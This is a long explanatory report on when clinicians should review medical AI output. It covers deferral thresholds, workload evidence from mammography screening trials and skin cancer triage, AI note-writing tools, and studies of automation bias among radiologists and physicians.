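A missed disease and a false alarm do different harm, so it makes sense to do the calculation separately for each kind of output. Suppose an AI that reads mammograms alone had the accuracy in the earlier example of 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer. It would recall 189 women, 149 of them healthy, and clear 9,811, ten of whom have cancer. If the same hypothetical reviewer checked the 189 recalls, she would cancel about 75 false alarms but also miss 0.4 cancers on average. Checking the 9,811 clearances would find five of the ten missed cancers, but it would also recall 98 healthy women and take about fifty times as much reading.

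Checking the recalls is well worth doing on almost any view of the harms. Checking the clearances is worthwhile only for someone who thinks a missed cancer is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as many people do. Counting the reading time raises that threshold further.

### Letting the AI settle some cases

A clinic can have clinicians review only some cases. Many diagnostic AIs give a score, such as the probability that disease is present, and two thresholds can split the cases by score. The AI clears patients below the lower threshold and reports disease above the upper one, and a clinician decides the cases in between. Vara, a company that sells mammography AI, calls its version "decision referral" and tested it on 24,501 screening examinations. The sorting by risk score in the MASAI trial was a milder form of the same idea.

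The thresholds follow from the same reasoning as the review test. If the AI's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 have the disease, then its chance of error is 10% at a score of 0.9 and 50% at 0.5. A clinician should decide the cases where their own chance of error is lower than the AI's. If a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm, the lower threshold should move down, so that the AI clears fewer patients without a human reader.

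Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, derived a rule of this kind and tested it in a fact-checking experiment, not a medical one. Online participants judged whether statements were true while seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The participants did better than the AI only when that estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside this range, they gave too much weight to their own opinion and would have done better to accept the AI's answer.

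In a second round, the researchers let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. This got 74.9% of statements right, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone, 72.3% for people who saw the AI's probability on every statement, and 68.9% for people who didn't see it. Accuracy was still 74.7% when the people judging the uncertain cases couldn't see the AI's probability, so nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases between the AI and people.

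That AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When Agarwal and colleagues redid the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, people kept a much smaller share of the cases, and splitting the cases between people and AI was only negligibly better than full automation. The participants were laypeople judging factual claims. A radiologist has more to add when reading a scan, so the middle range may close more slowly in medicine, but it should still narrow as the AI improves.

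Some direct evidence comes from radiology. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an economics working paper on radiologists who read images with AI help. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and didn't account for how much of it they already had. The economists concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was best to give each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI.

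### How a deferral rule is learned

Choosing two thresholds by hand is hard when only a few dozen patients in the available data have the disease, because many pairs of thresholds fit those cases equally well. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a method that avoids this problem. Google and DeepMind researchers developed it, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023. CoDoC works with a finished commercial product because it needs only the product's score, not its inner workings.

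1. A hospital collects past cases with three facts about each: the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the truth, for example from a biopsy.
2. The software estimates how the scores are spread among sick and healthy patients, separately for those whom the clinician judged rightly and wrongly. It smooths these estimates so that a handful of cases can't swing them.
3. Someone chooses a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity.
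4. The rule defers at every score where the clinician has the advantage under that weighting.

The number in the third step serves the same purpose as the ratio of *H*₁ to *H*₂, so someone using the software still has to make the value judgment and enter it.

In a test on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, a system that decided some cases itself and sent the rest for the usual double reading found as many cancers as double reading of every case. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per examination.

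The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial products that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. All five products did better than the radiologists, yet deferring some cases to the radiologists still reduced false alarms for three of them. Deferral brought no benefit with the two strongest products. To see whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let the software learn from the test cases themselves and use up to ten separate deferral ranges. Even then, it barely improved on the AI alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before paying for a deferral system.

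Newer methods called *learning to defer* train a second model to decide who should take each case. That model can use more than the score, including the image itself. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested this on 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read both with and without AI. The AI was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI 92.3%.

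The standard version, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, also scored 92.0%, so it added nothing. A version with a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's reading, reached 97.5% while passing 38% of cases to a person. This is in some tension with the fact-checking experiment, where showing people the AI's answer made little difference. The X-ray set is small, and the researchers had to pool the radiologists into one composite reader because different radiologists had read different images. They also found gains on two larger datasets, but with simulated AI-assisted readings. The size of the improvement needs to be confirmed with real readers.

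In another study, *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025), simpler methods mostly worked better than learned rules. The study compared two learned rules with five methods that only estimate how unsure the AI is and defer above a threshold. The AI's task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in about 100,000 photographs of the retina. The learned rules worked at first, but as they deferred more cases, accuracy on the remaining ones fell. Small changes in the cost setting also caused large changes in how many cases they deferred. One of them had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred eyes with glaucoma, whether or not the AI would have judged them correctly. Most of the uncertainty methods worked better, though they were overconfident and deferred very few cases at most settings.

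Some cases are uncertain because information is missing, and a clinician who receives such a case lacks it too. *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, a 2026 paper on clinical language models, therefore also lets the model ask for more information about the patient before it answers or hands over the case.

### What clinicians do with the cases they receive

Simulations such as CoDoC's assume that clinicians judge a deferred case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians. The clinicians read written cases of hospital patients with severe breathing trouble and chose treatments for three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. An AI gave a score for each cause. For some clinicians, the system hid its wrong scores, along with a few right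 ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to them.

On the causes where the AI was wrong or deferred, clinicians without AI chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong scores and 55% for those who saw the deferral message. The difference between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the message clearly left more conditions untreated. They failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% for clinicians without AI, while the rate of unnecessary treatment was about the same in both groups.

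When the AI gave no score for a disease, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they all had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. The rise was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had, which suggests that practice helps, though the study was too small to establish this. The AI also withheld its score for one cause while scoring the others, so handing over a whole case may not have the same effect. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a clinician's accuracy on deferred cases will match the accuracy in its old records. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence scores of medical AI, describes deferral as moving error rather than removing it.

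### Giving the clinician and the AI different work

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol carry the idea of dividing the work beyond thresholds. In a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, they argued that radiologists and AI should have separate roles and should not examine the same images side by side. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, sets out three forms:

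- **AI first.** The AI prepares the case, for example by gathering the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist interprets the images, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The AI handles some cases, a radiologist handles others, and the two share the rest.

Rajpurkar and Topol favor case allocation. Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* describes three ways they see to do it: the AI can rule out normal cases, or either the patient's risk or the complexity of the case can determine who reads the images. They don't expect hospitals to stick to one form. Rajpurkar's example is a trauma center that uses the AI-first form for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first form when teaching junior doctors. He also has a commercial interest, since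 Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* reports that he co-founded a2z Radiology AI.

Only case allocation can take a person out of a case altogether. The other two forms still involve a human check, which is easier in the doctor-first form by the review test. A radiologist who has just interpreted a scan knows what the report should say, so checking the AI's draft is quick and catches most errors. In the AI-first form, a radiologist who receives an AI's summary of the history can't easily notice that it leaves out an earlier cancer, because finding the gap means opening the records that the summary was supposed to replace. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves think AI has to get much better at handling such context before hospitals can use the AI-first form widely. The doctor-first form saves less time, however, because a person still reads every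 image.

The editorial proposes a framework and calls for pilot programs to test it. Its case rests largely on evidence that AI assistance often disappoints, which may become outdated. Rajpurkar told Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, that this evidence comes from fairly narrow tools, and that systems able to detect many conditions at once "might completely change this equation".

### Where the calculation fails

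To apply the review test, a clinic must know its AI's error rate. That rate varies from place to place even with the same software, partly because a disease is more common in some places than in others. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees clinical AI at Radiology Partners, explained to Orenstein that an AI's negative results are more reliable where a disease is rare.

Suppose an AI has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. In a screening program where 1 person in 100 has the disease, about 1 in 900 of the people this hypothetical AI clears would have it. In an emergency department where 20 in 100 have the disease, about 1 in 37 of those cleared would have it. Letting the AI clear patients without a human check could therefore be sensible in the screening program but reckless in the emergency department.

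New equipment and new populations can also make the AI itself less accurate. When Wundram and Baumgartner tested their glaucoma models on photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, none of the models classified them acceptably, so there was no point in testing the deferral rules. Dvijotham and colleagues' AI did worse at an American screening center that was new to it than in Britain. But after they retrained the deferral rule on local cases, the combined system did better than either the AI or the center's own radiologists, with 55% fewer human readings. They report some improvement with as few as 40 local cases. This favors setting the rule separately at each site rather than copying another hospital's thresholds.

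An average error rate can also hide a group of patients for whom the AI is much worse. Suppose an AI is wrong in 11% of cases for a tenth of the patients and in 1% for everyone else, which is 2% overall. With the same invented reviewer as before, review removes 4.6 errors per 100 cases in the small group and adds half an error per 100 among the other patients, so the total number of errors barely changes. The clinic should review only the small group, but it can't tell this from the average error rate.

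The British mammography AI raised clearly more false alarms than human readers among women over 70. CoDoC wasn't given the women's ages, but it deferred more of their cases because the AI's scores for them tended to fall in the range where CoDoC defers. This closed much of the gap with the human reader, but not all of it.

A rule with two thresholds sends a clinician only the cases that fall between them, so a confident mistake by the AI takes effect without anyone seeing it. This can happen when a crucial part of the patient's history is missing from the file. Confident errors also do damage when a person reviews the case. According to *OmniMed-Jev*, recent research found that overconfident AI output made clinicians less accurate even after training in AI literacy.

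The practical safeguard is to have clinicians check a random sample of the cases that the AI settled by itself. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a small study outside medicine in which one AI model checked drafts written by AI, sets the sample size at 3 divided by the highest error rate at which skipping review would still be acceptable. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *n* checks in a row find nothing wrong is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *n* is 3 / *q*.

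With the reviewer in the first example, review stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 2%, so a clinic would need about 150 checks without an error before dropping it. For an AI that clears mammograms and misses one cancer in 1,000 clearances, the number is 3,000, and the clinic would have to follow those women for several years to learn whether the AI had missed any cancers.

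## Does handing a task to AI reduce the workload?

The review test counts the minutes a clinician spends checking an AI's output. Hospitals usually buy AI because they expect it to save staff time. In breast screening it does, but by less than the headline percentages suggest, because reading a mammogram is quick and following up a suspicious one is slow. Software that drafts visit notes seems to make the work less tiring without saving much time, and some diagnostic and alerting tools have increased the workload. The largest savings come when the AI completes a visit without the specialist seeing the patient. Even then, the specialist usually sees another patient instead, so the clinic treats more people and its staff work as much as before.

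### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on workload comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography screening trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Software called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations got each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, two read those with a score of 10, and radiologists made every decision. They could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could turn on marks at suspicious spots after a first look without them.

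Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group, a fall of 44.2%. Most of that fall followed from the design. If nine scans in ten get one reading instead of two, the average drops from 2 readings to 1.1, a fall of 45%. Nobody knew beforehand whether the women would be worse off.

On the measures available so far, screening results were no worse with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, or 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women. That is 29% more, with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

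The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, and some were already visible on the earlier images. They are also rare, at fewer than two per 1,000 women, so the trial needed about 100,000 participants. The researchers set out to show that reading with AI was noninferior, meaning that the interval cancer rate in the AI group was no more than 20% higher than in the other group. The criterion was that the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's had to lie below 1.20.

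Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening therefore passed the non-inferiority test, but narrowly, since the same data would have failed with a 15% margin. The interval also includes 1, so the 12% difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from about 33 fewer interval cancers to about 17 more among the 53,043 women in the AI group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as an established reduction, which the trial does not support.

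Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they were bigger, and others might never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues argue that most of them matter, because the increase was mainly in small invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes, with no rise in the lowest-grade early cancers. Data from later screening rounds should help settle this. Meanwhile, treating these additional patients adds to the workload.

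Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The study's radiologists were mostly experienced, and it used one AI product with one make of mammography machine. Even so, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method.

### From readings to hours

MASAI measured the number of readings, each of which takes little time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, estimated how much of radiologists' time reading takes up in Norway, where two radiologists read every mammogram. They collected staffing figures from all 16 of the country's breast centers and reading times from its screening database. The average reading took 41 seconds, which they rounded up to a minute to be safe. At that rate,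 reading about 247,000 examinations twice would take 6.5 working years, or 9% of the time of the radiologists at those centers. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would halve the reading time, which would reduce the radiologists' total work by 4.5%.

The rest of their work includes examining women with symptoms, taking biopsies and seeing the women whom the program recalls. Hovda and colleagues put a recall at an hour of a radiologist's time, as much as 60 readings. That gives a simple balance for each woman screened:

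Time saved = readings avoided × time per reading − extra recalls × time per recall

If AI saves a one-minute reading per woman and each recall takes an hour, the saving disappears once recalls rise by 1 in 60 women, or about 1.7 percentage points. In Norway, that would be a rise from 3.2% of women to about 4.9%. Hovda and colleagues calculate that at a recall rate of 5.5%, the extra recalls would take 4.6 working years, more than the 3.3 that AI would save.

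In the MASAI trial, AI saved much more reading time than it added in recall work. The AI group had roughly 48,800 fewer readings than it would have had under double reading, which at a minute each saves a little over 800 hours. It had about 80 extra recalls, which at an hour each adds 80 hours, and even that difference could be due to chance. But the 800 hours saved by screening 53,000 women with AI are less than two-thirds of one Norwegian radiologist's working year. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be the additional cancers it helps to find.

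The scans that AI takes away may each take less than a minute to read. In the German screening program, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the AI had labeled normal and between 30 and 99 seconds on the others. The AI labeled 56.7% of scans normal, but removing them would save well under that share of the reading time. Similarly, in a simulation using British data, replacing the second reader with Google's mammography AI cut reading time by only 32%, although a second reader does about half the readings, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

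### When no clinician looks

Letting the AI clear scans by itself can reduce the workload further. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the reading workload fell by 63.6% in a Spanish trial that did this with low-risk examinations. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

For every 1,000 women, that is about 1,270 fewer readings and seven more recalls. At a minute per reading, the clinic saves 21 hours and spends seven of them on the recalls. If the cleared scans would have taken only 16 seconds each, as in Germany, it saves less than six hours, and the recalls take up all of that time. The actual saving is probably between the two, because 16 seconds is a median and some readings take much longer. A clinic might still want the extra cancer found per 1,000 women, but it should not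 expect many spare hours.

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, introduced the same software in November 2021 but still has a radiologist read every scan. For low-risk scans, the AI is the first reader and one radiologist is the second. Two radiologists read the rest. Vejborg (2026) reports in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* that this cut readings by 33.5%.

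| Program | Who reads a low-risk scan | Fall in reading workload | Recalls, with AI and without | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One radiologist | 44.2% | 2.1% and 1.9% | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Capital Region, Denmark | The AI and one radiologist | 33.5% | 2.5% and 3.1% | 8.2 and 7.0 |
| Spanish trial | The AI alone | 63.6% | 5.5% and 4.8% | 7.3 and 6.3 |

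The Danish figures compare one period with the next, so they are weaker evidence than MASAI's. The recall rate just before AI was introduced was unusually high, up from 2.5% in the previous round, so part of the fall may be a return to normal.

In the Danish program, a radiologist still read each of the 53,438 low-risk examinations. The radiologists recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers, so 201 of the recalls were false alarms. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the woman's last mammogram, which the radiologists could look up and the AI could not. At a minute per scan, that is about 64 hours of reading per cancer found. How many cancers radiologists find also depends on whether they can stay alert through thousands of normal scans.

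Replacing every radiologist with AI would have greatly increased the follow-up work. Before the launch, Vejborg's group simulated an AI reading 114,421 past examinations alone, set to catch as many cancers as the radiologists had. It would have raised 5,825 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' 2,107. Vejborg estimates that one diagnostic work-up takes as long as 30 to 50 readings, so the extra false alarms would have used up between half and four-fifths of the time saved. In a second simulation, the AI cleared only the lowest-risk women and recalled only the highest-risk ones, and radiologists read the rest. This approach caught almost as many cancers as the radiologists had, with 25% fewer false alarms. Both simulations used software that is now several years old, but they show how much the amount of follow-up work depends on the way a program uses its AI.

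The UK's National Health Service (NHS) already lets an AI discharge some patients from its urgent skin cancer pathway. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyzes magnified smartphone photographs of skin lesions that a general practitioner (GP) has referred as possible cancer. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, hospitals may use it as an automated tool or with a "second read" by a health professional. In the automated version, patients whose lesions DERM labels benign leave the urgent pathway with written advice, and no dermatologist looks at their photographs. Patients with black or brown skin get a human review as well, because there is little data on DERM's accuracy for them. DERM had assessed more than 260,000 NHS patients by December 2025, according to Skin Analytics' *The world's most advanced AI skin cancer pathways*.

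Only 6% of urgent skin cancer referrals turn out to be cancer, and the NHS does not have enough dermatologists. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, has given the AI tool DERM conditional approval while it gathers more evidence. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, automated use could roughly halve the number of eligible lesions that go on to a dermatologist. Much of that reduction is lost if a person reviews the AI's discharges. At two hospital trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of them. But NICE's outside assessors estimate that review would also raise the share of cancers caught from about 95% to 98%.

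Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that the AI system DERM assessed at a trust in Greater Manchester, where a dermatologist reviews every discharge it proposes. Of those lesions, 274 (22.3%) never needed an in-person appointment. Dermatologists still had to look at 208 photographs that DERM could not analyze and remotely review its 311 proposed discharges. They agreed with 231 and called 80 patients in. Four of the 80 had cancer that DERM had labeled benign, three of them basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. Earnshaw and colleagues think these findings make it premature to remove the human check.

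Discharging patients from the urgent pathway may also just move the work elsewhere. DERM recognizes six kinds of benign lesion and two kinds of pre-cancer, whereas a dermatologist can also diagnose and treat other conditions, such as psoriasis, at the same visit. NICE's clinical experts worried that many patients would join the routine queue, and its lay members worried that people who did not trust a verdict from an AI alone would go back to their GP. NICE noted that a good remote dermatology service without AI can also cut referrals, and it asked for evidence comparing the two.

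### Support that adds work

When an AI only advises or drafts, the clinician still has to decide every case and also has to deal with the AI's output. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* meta-analysis of 21 studies covering 2,885 health professionals, compares clinicians' perceived workload with different kinds of AI. Most of the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate the mental demand, time pressure and effort of a task.

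Thirteen of the studies tested *ambient* AI, which listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. Clinicians using it reported less effort, less time pressure and less burnout. Mental demand also fell on average, but that estimate comes from two studies that disagreed, and its confidence interval includes zero. Most participants were volunteers keen to try the software, few studies lasted longer than three months, and most of the evidence comes from two products. According to the meta-analysis, the effect on burnout in a new clinic could range from a large fall to a rise.

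AI note-writing tools reduce how demanding doctors find their work much more than they reduce the time it takes. In the largest randomized trial, 238 physicians in 14 specialties used one of two products or neither. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time on notes, while DAX Copilot users had no clear time savings, but both groups rated their work as much less demanding. At the American health system Sutter Health, an investor in the product it tested, note-writing fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment. That saves a doctor with 20 appointments a day 18 minutes, but in pieces too short to fit in another patient. An earlier simulation with seven junior doctors found a much larger reduction, from 128 seconds to 27 for a progress note.

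A likely reason is that clinicians now check notes instead of writing them. A doctor has to read the draft, compare it with what the patient said, fix it and sign it. This may be less tiring than writing a note in the evening, but it takes time. None of the 21 studies measured the work of checking directly, so this explanation still needs testing.

AI-drafted replies to patients' messages raise the same problem. In one study, 162 physicians received GPT-4 drafts in their inboxes for five weeks. They used only about 20% of the drafts, though their rating of the task's difficulty fell from 61.3 to 47.3. If reading a draft takes 30 seconds and a usable one saves two minutes of typing, a doctor who reads every draft saves time only when more than a quarter are usable. At 20%, the doctor loses about six seconds per message. These timings are invented, and current models write better drafts than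 GPT-4 did, but a clinic can calculate its own break-even point by dividing the reading time by the typing time saved.

The results for diagnostic tools were mixed, and the evidence on them is of very low certainty, according to the meta-analysis. When radiologists at a German hospital used AI to help find prostate cancer on MRI scans, their diagnoses improved, but their average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, which would not help a hospital clear a backlog. At a children's emergency department in the United States, an AI that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raised the staff's workload score from 43 to 57. Two other decision aids lowered staff workload in simulated emergencies. One difference may be that staff choose when to open a guide, whereas an alert interrupts them whether or not they want help.

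### Where the saved time goes

Even if an AI saves a department several hours a week, the department's total work may not shrink, for reasons that have little to do with the AI's quality.

Most departments have patients waiting. English dermatology services had a backlog of 441,000 appointments in July 2024, so a dermatologist with a free hour can use it well by seeing another patient. Gommers hopes that time saved in screening will shorten waiting times in the same way. But the department would still need the same number of staff, so a manager who expected to save on salaries would not.

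Demand can also grow because a service has become easier to provide. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists could read each scan faster, and the number of scans kept climbing, although better scanners and aging populations also contributed. The German researchers expect the breast screening workload to grow because guidelines now recommend mammograms for women in their forties and early seventies, whom many programs did not invite before. Hospitals may also use the time saved to read better images. Digital breast tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices, takes longer to read than an ordinary mammogram, and Hovda and colleagues suggest that replacing one reader with AI could offset some of that extra time.

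A more sensitive tool also adds work, because every additional finding leads to an appointment, often a biopsy and sometimes treatment. The staff who do this work may not be the ones whose reading the AI replaced. The 76 extra cancers detected in MASAI meant more work for surgeons and pathologists, and the 44% reduction in reading workload does not include their hours.

Finally, an AI that settles the easy cases leaves the clinician with the hard ones. In the Danish program, radiologists recalled 0.4% of the women in the low-risk group and 6.65% of everyone else. If the AI cleared the low-risk group without a radiologist, radiologists would read far fewer scans, but the remaining scans would be about 16 times as likely to need a recall as those the AI cleared. The old number of minutes per scan would then be too few. Radiologists would also lose the rest that easy cases give them between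 difficult ones, which a count of readings does not measure.

Even so, an older trial from Bangladesh shows that handing a task to AI can raise output substantially. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes the AI, published the trial with colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2023. The AI examines retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned 105 days at an eye clinic to use the AI's result or not. On AI days, patients whom the software found free of the disease could finish their visit without seeing the specialist. Specialists completed 1.59 visits per hour on those days, compared with 1.14 on the others, a 40% increase.

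The result differs from mammography because each patient the AI cleared freed a whole consultation, whereas a cleared mammogram frees a minute or less. The clinic also had more patients to fill the freed time. The trial measured visits, not eyesight, and it took place in one clinic with a task that suits AI unusually well, so its 40% figure does not predict results in other departments. The specialists treated more patients per hour, but the trial did not show that their working day got shorter.

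### What a hospital should measure

A hospital should first decide whether it wants fewer hours of work, more patients treated, shorter waits, less exhausted staff or better diagnoses. An AI can improve one of these and worsen another. The MRI software improved diagnoses but made readings take longer, and the note-writing software eased the strain on doctors but saved them little time.

A hospital that wants AI to save hours should measure clinicians' time per patient from referral to final diagnosis, including arbitration, recalls and biopsies by other departments. A pilot needs this figure from before the AI is introduced, but few hospitals think to collect it then. The hospital should also track the recall or referral rate, since a rise of one or two percentage points can cancel the savings. It should record both measures separately for the cases the AI settles and the cases it passes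 on, and adjust the schedule if the cases passed on have become harder.

A workload estimate should also count the cases the AI cannot take, because staff must keep the old workflow running for them. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues found that the AI could not read 10.4% of the examinations it received. About a quarter of the skin lesions on the urgent NHS pathway are unsuitable for DERM. Setup also takes staff time. When Google's mammography AI went to 12 NHS sites, the images differed enough from its earlier data that the researchers had to reset its threshold. Hovda and colleagues point out that local testing and quality checks fall to radiologists, physicists and IT staff, who are often scarce themselves.

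Comparing one year with the next is a poor way to measure the effects of AI, as the Danish recall rates showed. A fair comparison need not be expensive. The clinic in Bangladesh randomly assigned whole days to run with or without the AI. In MASAI, the radiologists rolled a die before each reading session to decide which group's scans they would read.

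## Can clinicians reliably supervise an AI that is usually right?

The examples of the review test assumed that a reviewer catches the same share of the AI's errors however rare they are. That is probably too optimistic, because people tend to relax when they check a system that is usually right, and a better AI gives them more reason to. On present evidence, a clinician who reviews a good AI catches some of its errors, but not reliably enough to be the main safeguard. Several remedies look sensible, but researchers have tested few of them directly.

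### Why a better AI is harder to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. The operator also loses practice because the machine handles the ordinary situations, but still has to take over in the unusual ones that need the most skill.

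Bainbridge drew on vigilance research, which grew out of work on wartime radar operators. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally moved two steps at once. They missed more of these double steps after the first half hour. Reading a scan is more absorbing than watching a dial, so the half-hour figure doesn't apply directly to medicine. But AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI model rarely makes errors, and may miss the few it does make.

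In the earlier example of an AI that reads mammograms alone, the AI missed cancer in ten of the 9,811 mammograms it cleared, or about one in 980. A radiologist who checked 100 cleared mammograms a day would come across one missed cancer about every two working weeks.

Suppose that because errors are rare, the reviewer in the earlier example catches only 25% of them instead of 50%. The error rate below which her review does more harm than good then rises from just under 2% to just under 4%. Patients are still better off with the more accurate AI. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer catches half of the errors, five errors per 100 cases get through. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, only 0.9 get through, even with a nearly useless review that catches a tenth of the errors.

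### What happens when the AI is wrong

To measure automation bias, researchers often include deliberate errors in the advice that an AI appears to give. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several such experiments, including one by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each image, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

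| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't predict what happens in a real clinic, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than with a working product, and no patient's care depended on the answers. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Real consequences might make radiologists more careful, but rarer errors would give them less reason to be suspicious.

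The effect was smaller when the task was closer to routine work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall but led to a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning that experts gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, while those who were more confident in their AI-assisted answers relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they checked the AI's answer.

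An AI can also mislead a reader by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 examinations with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers looked less often and for less time in those cases.

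False marks on healthy tissue did much less damage. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that readers handled them well and kept their specificity. This is probably because readers can examine a marked spot and reject it, but a missing mark doesn't prompt them to look. The study had only ten readers, and its cases contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would. Still, these results are a concern for any program that plans to have people check an AI's clearances, because missed cancers are the errors those checks are meant to catch.

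Written advice can have a similar effect. In a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those who received the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. Training didn't prevent the harm, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether training reduced it.

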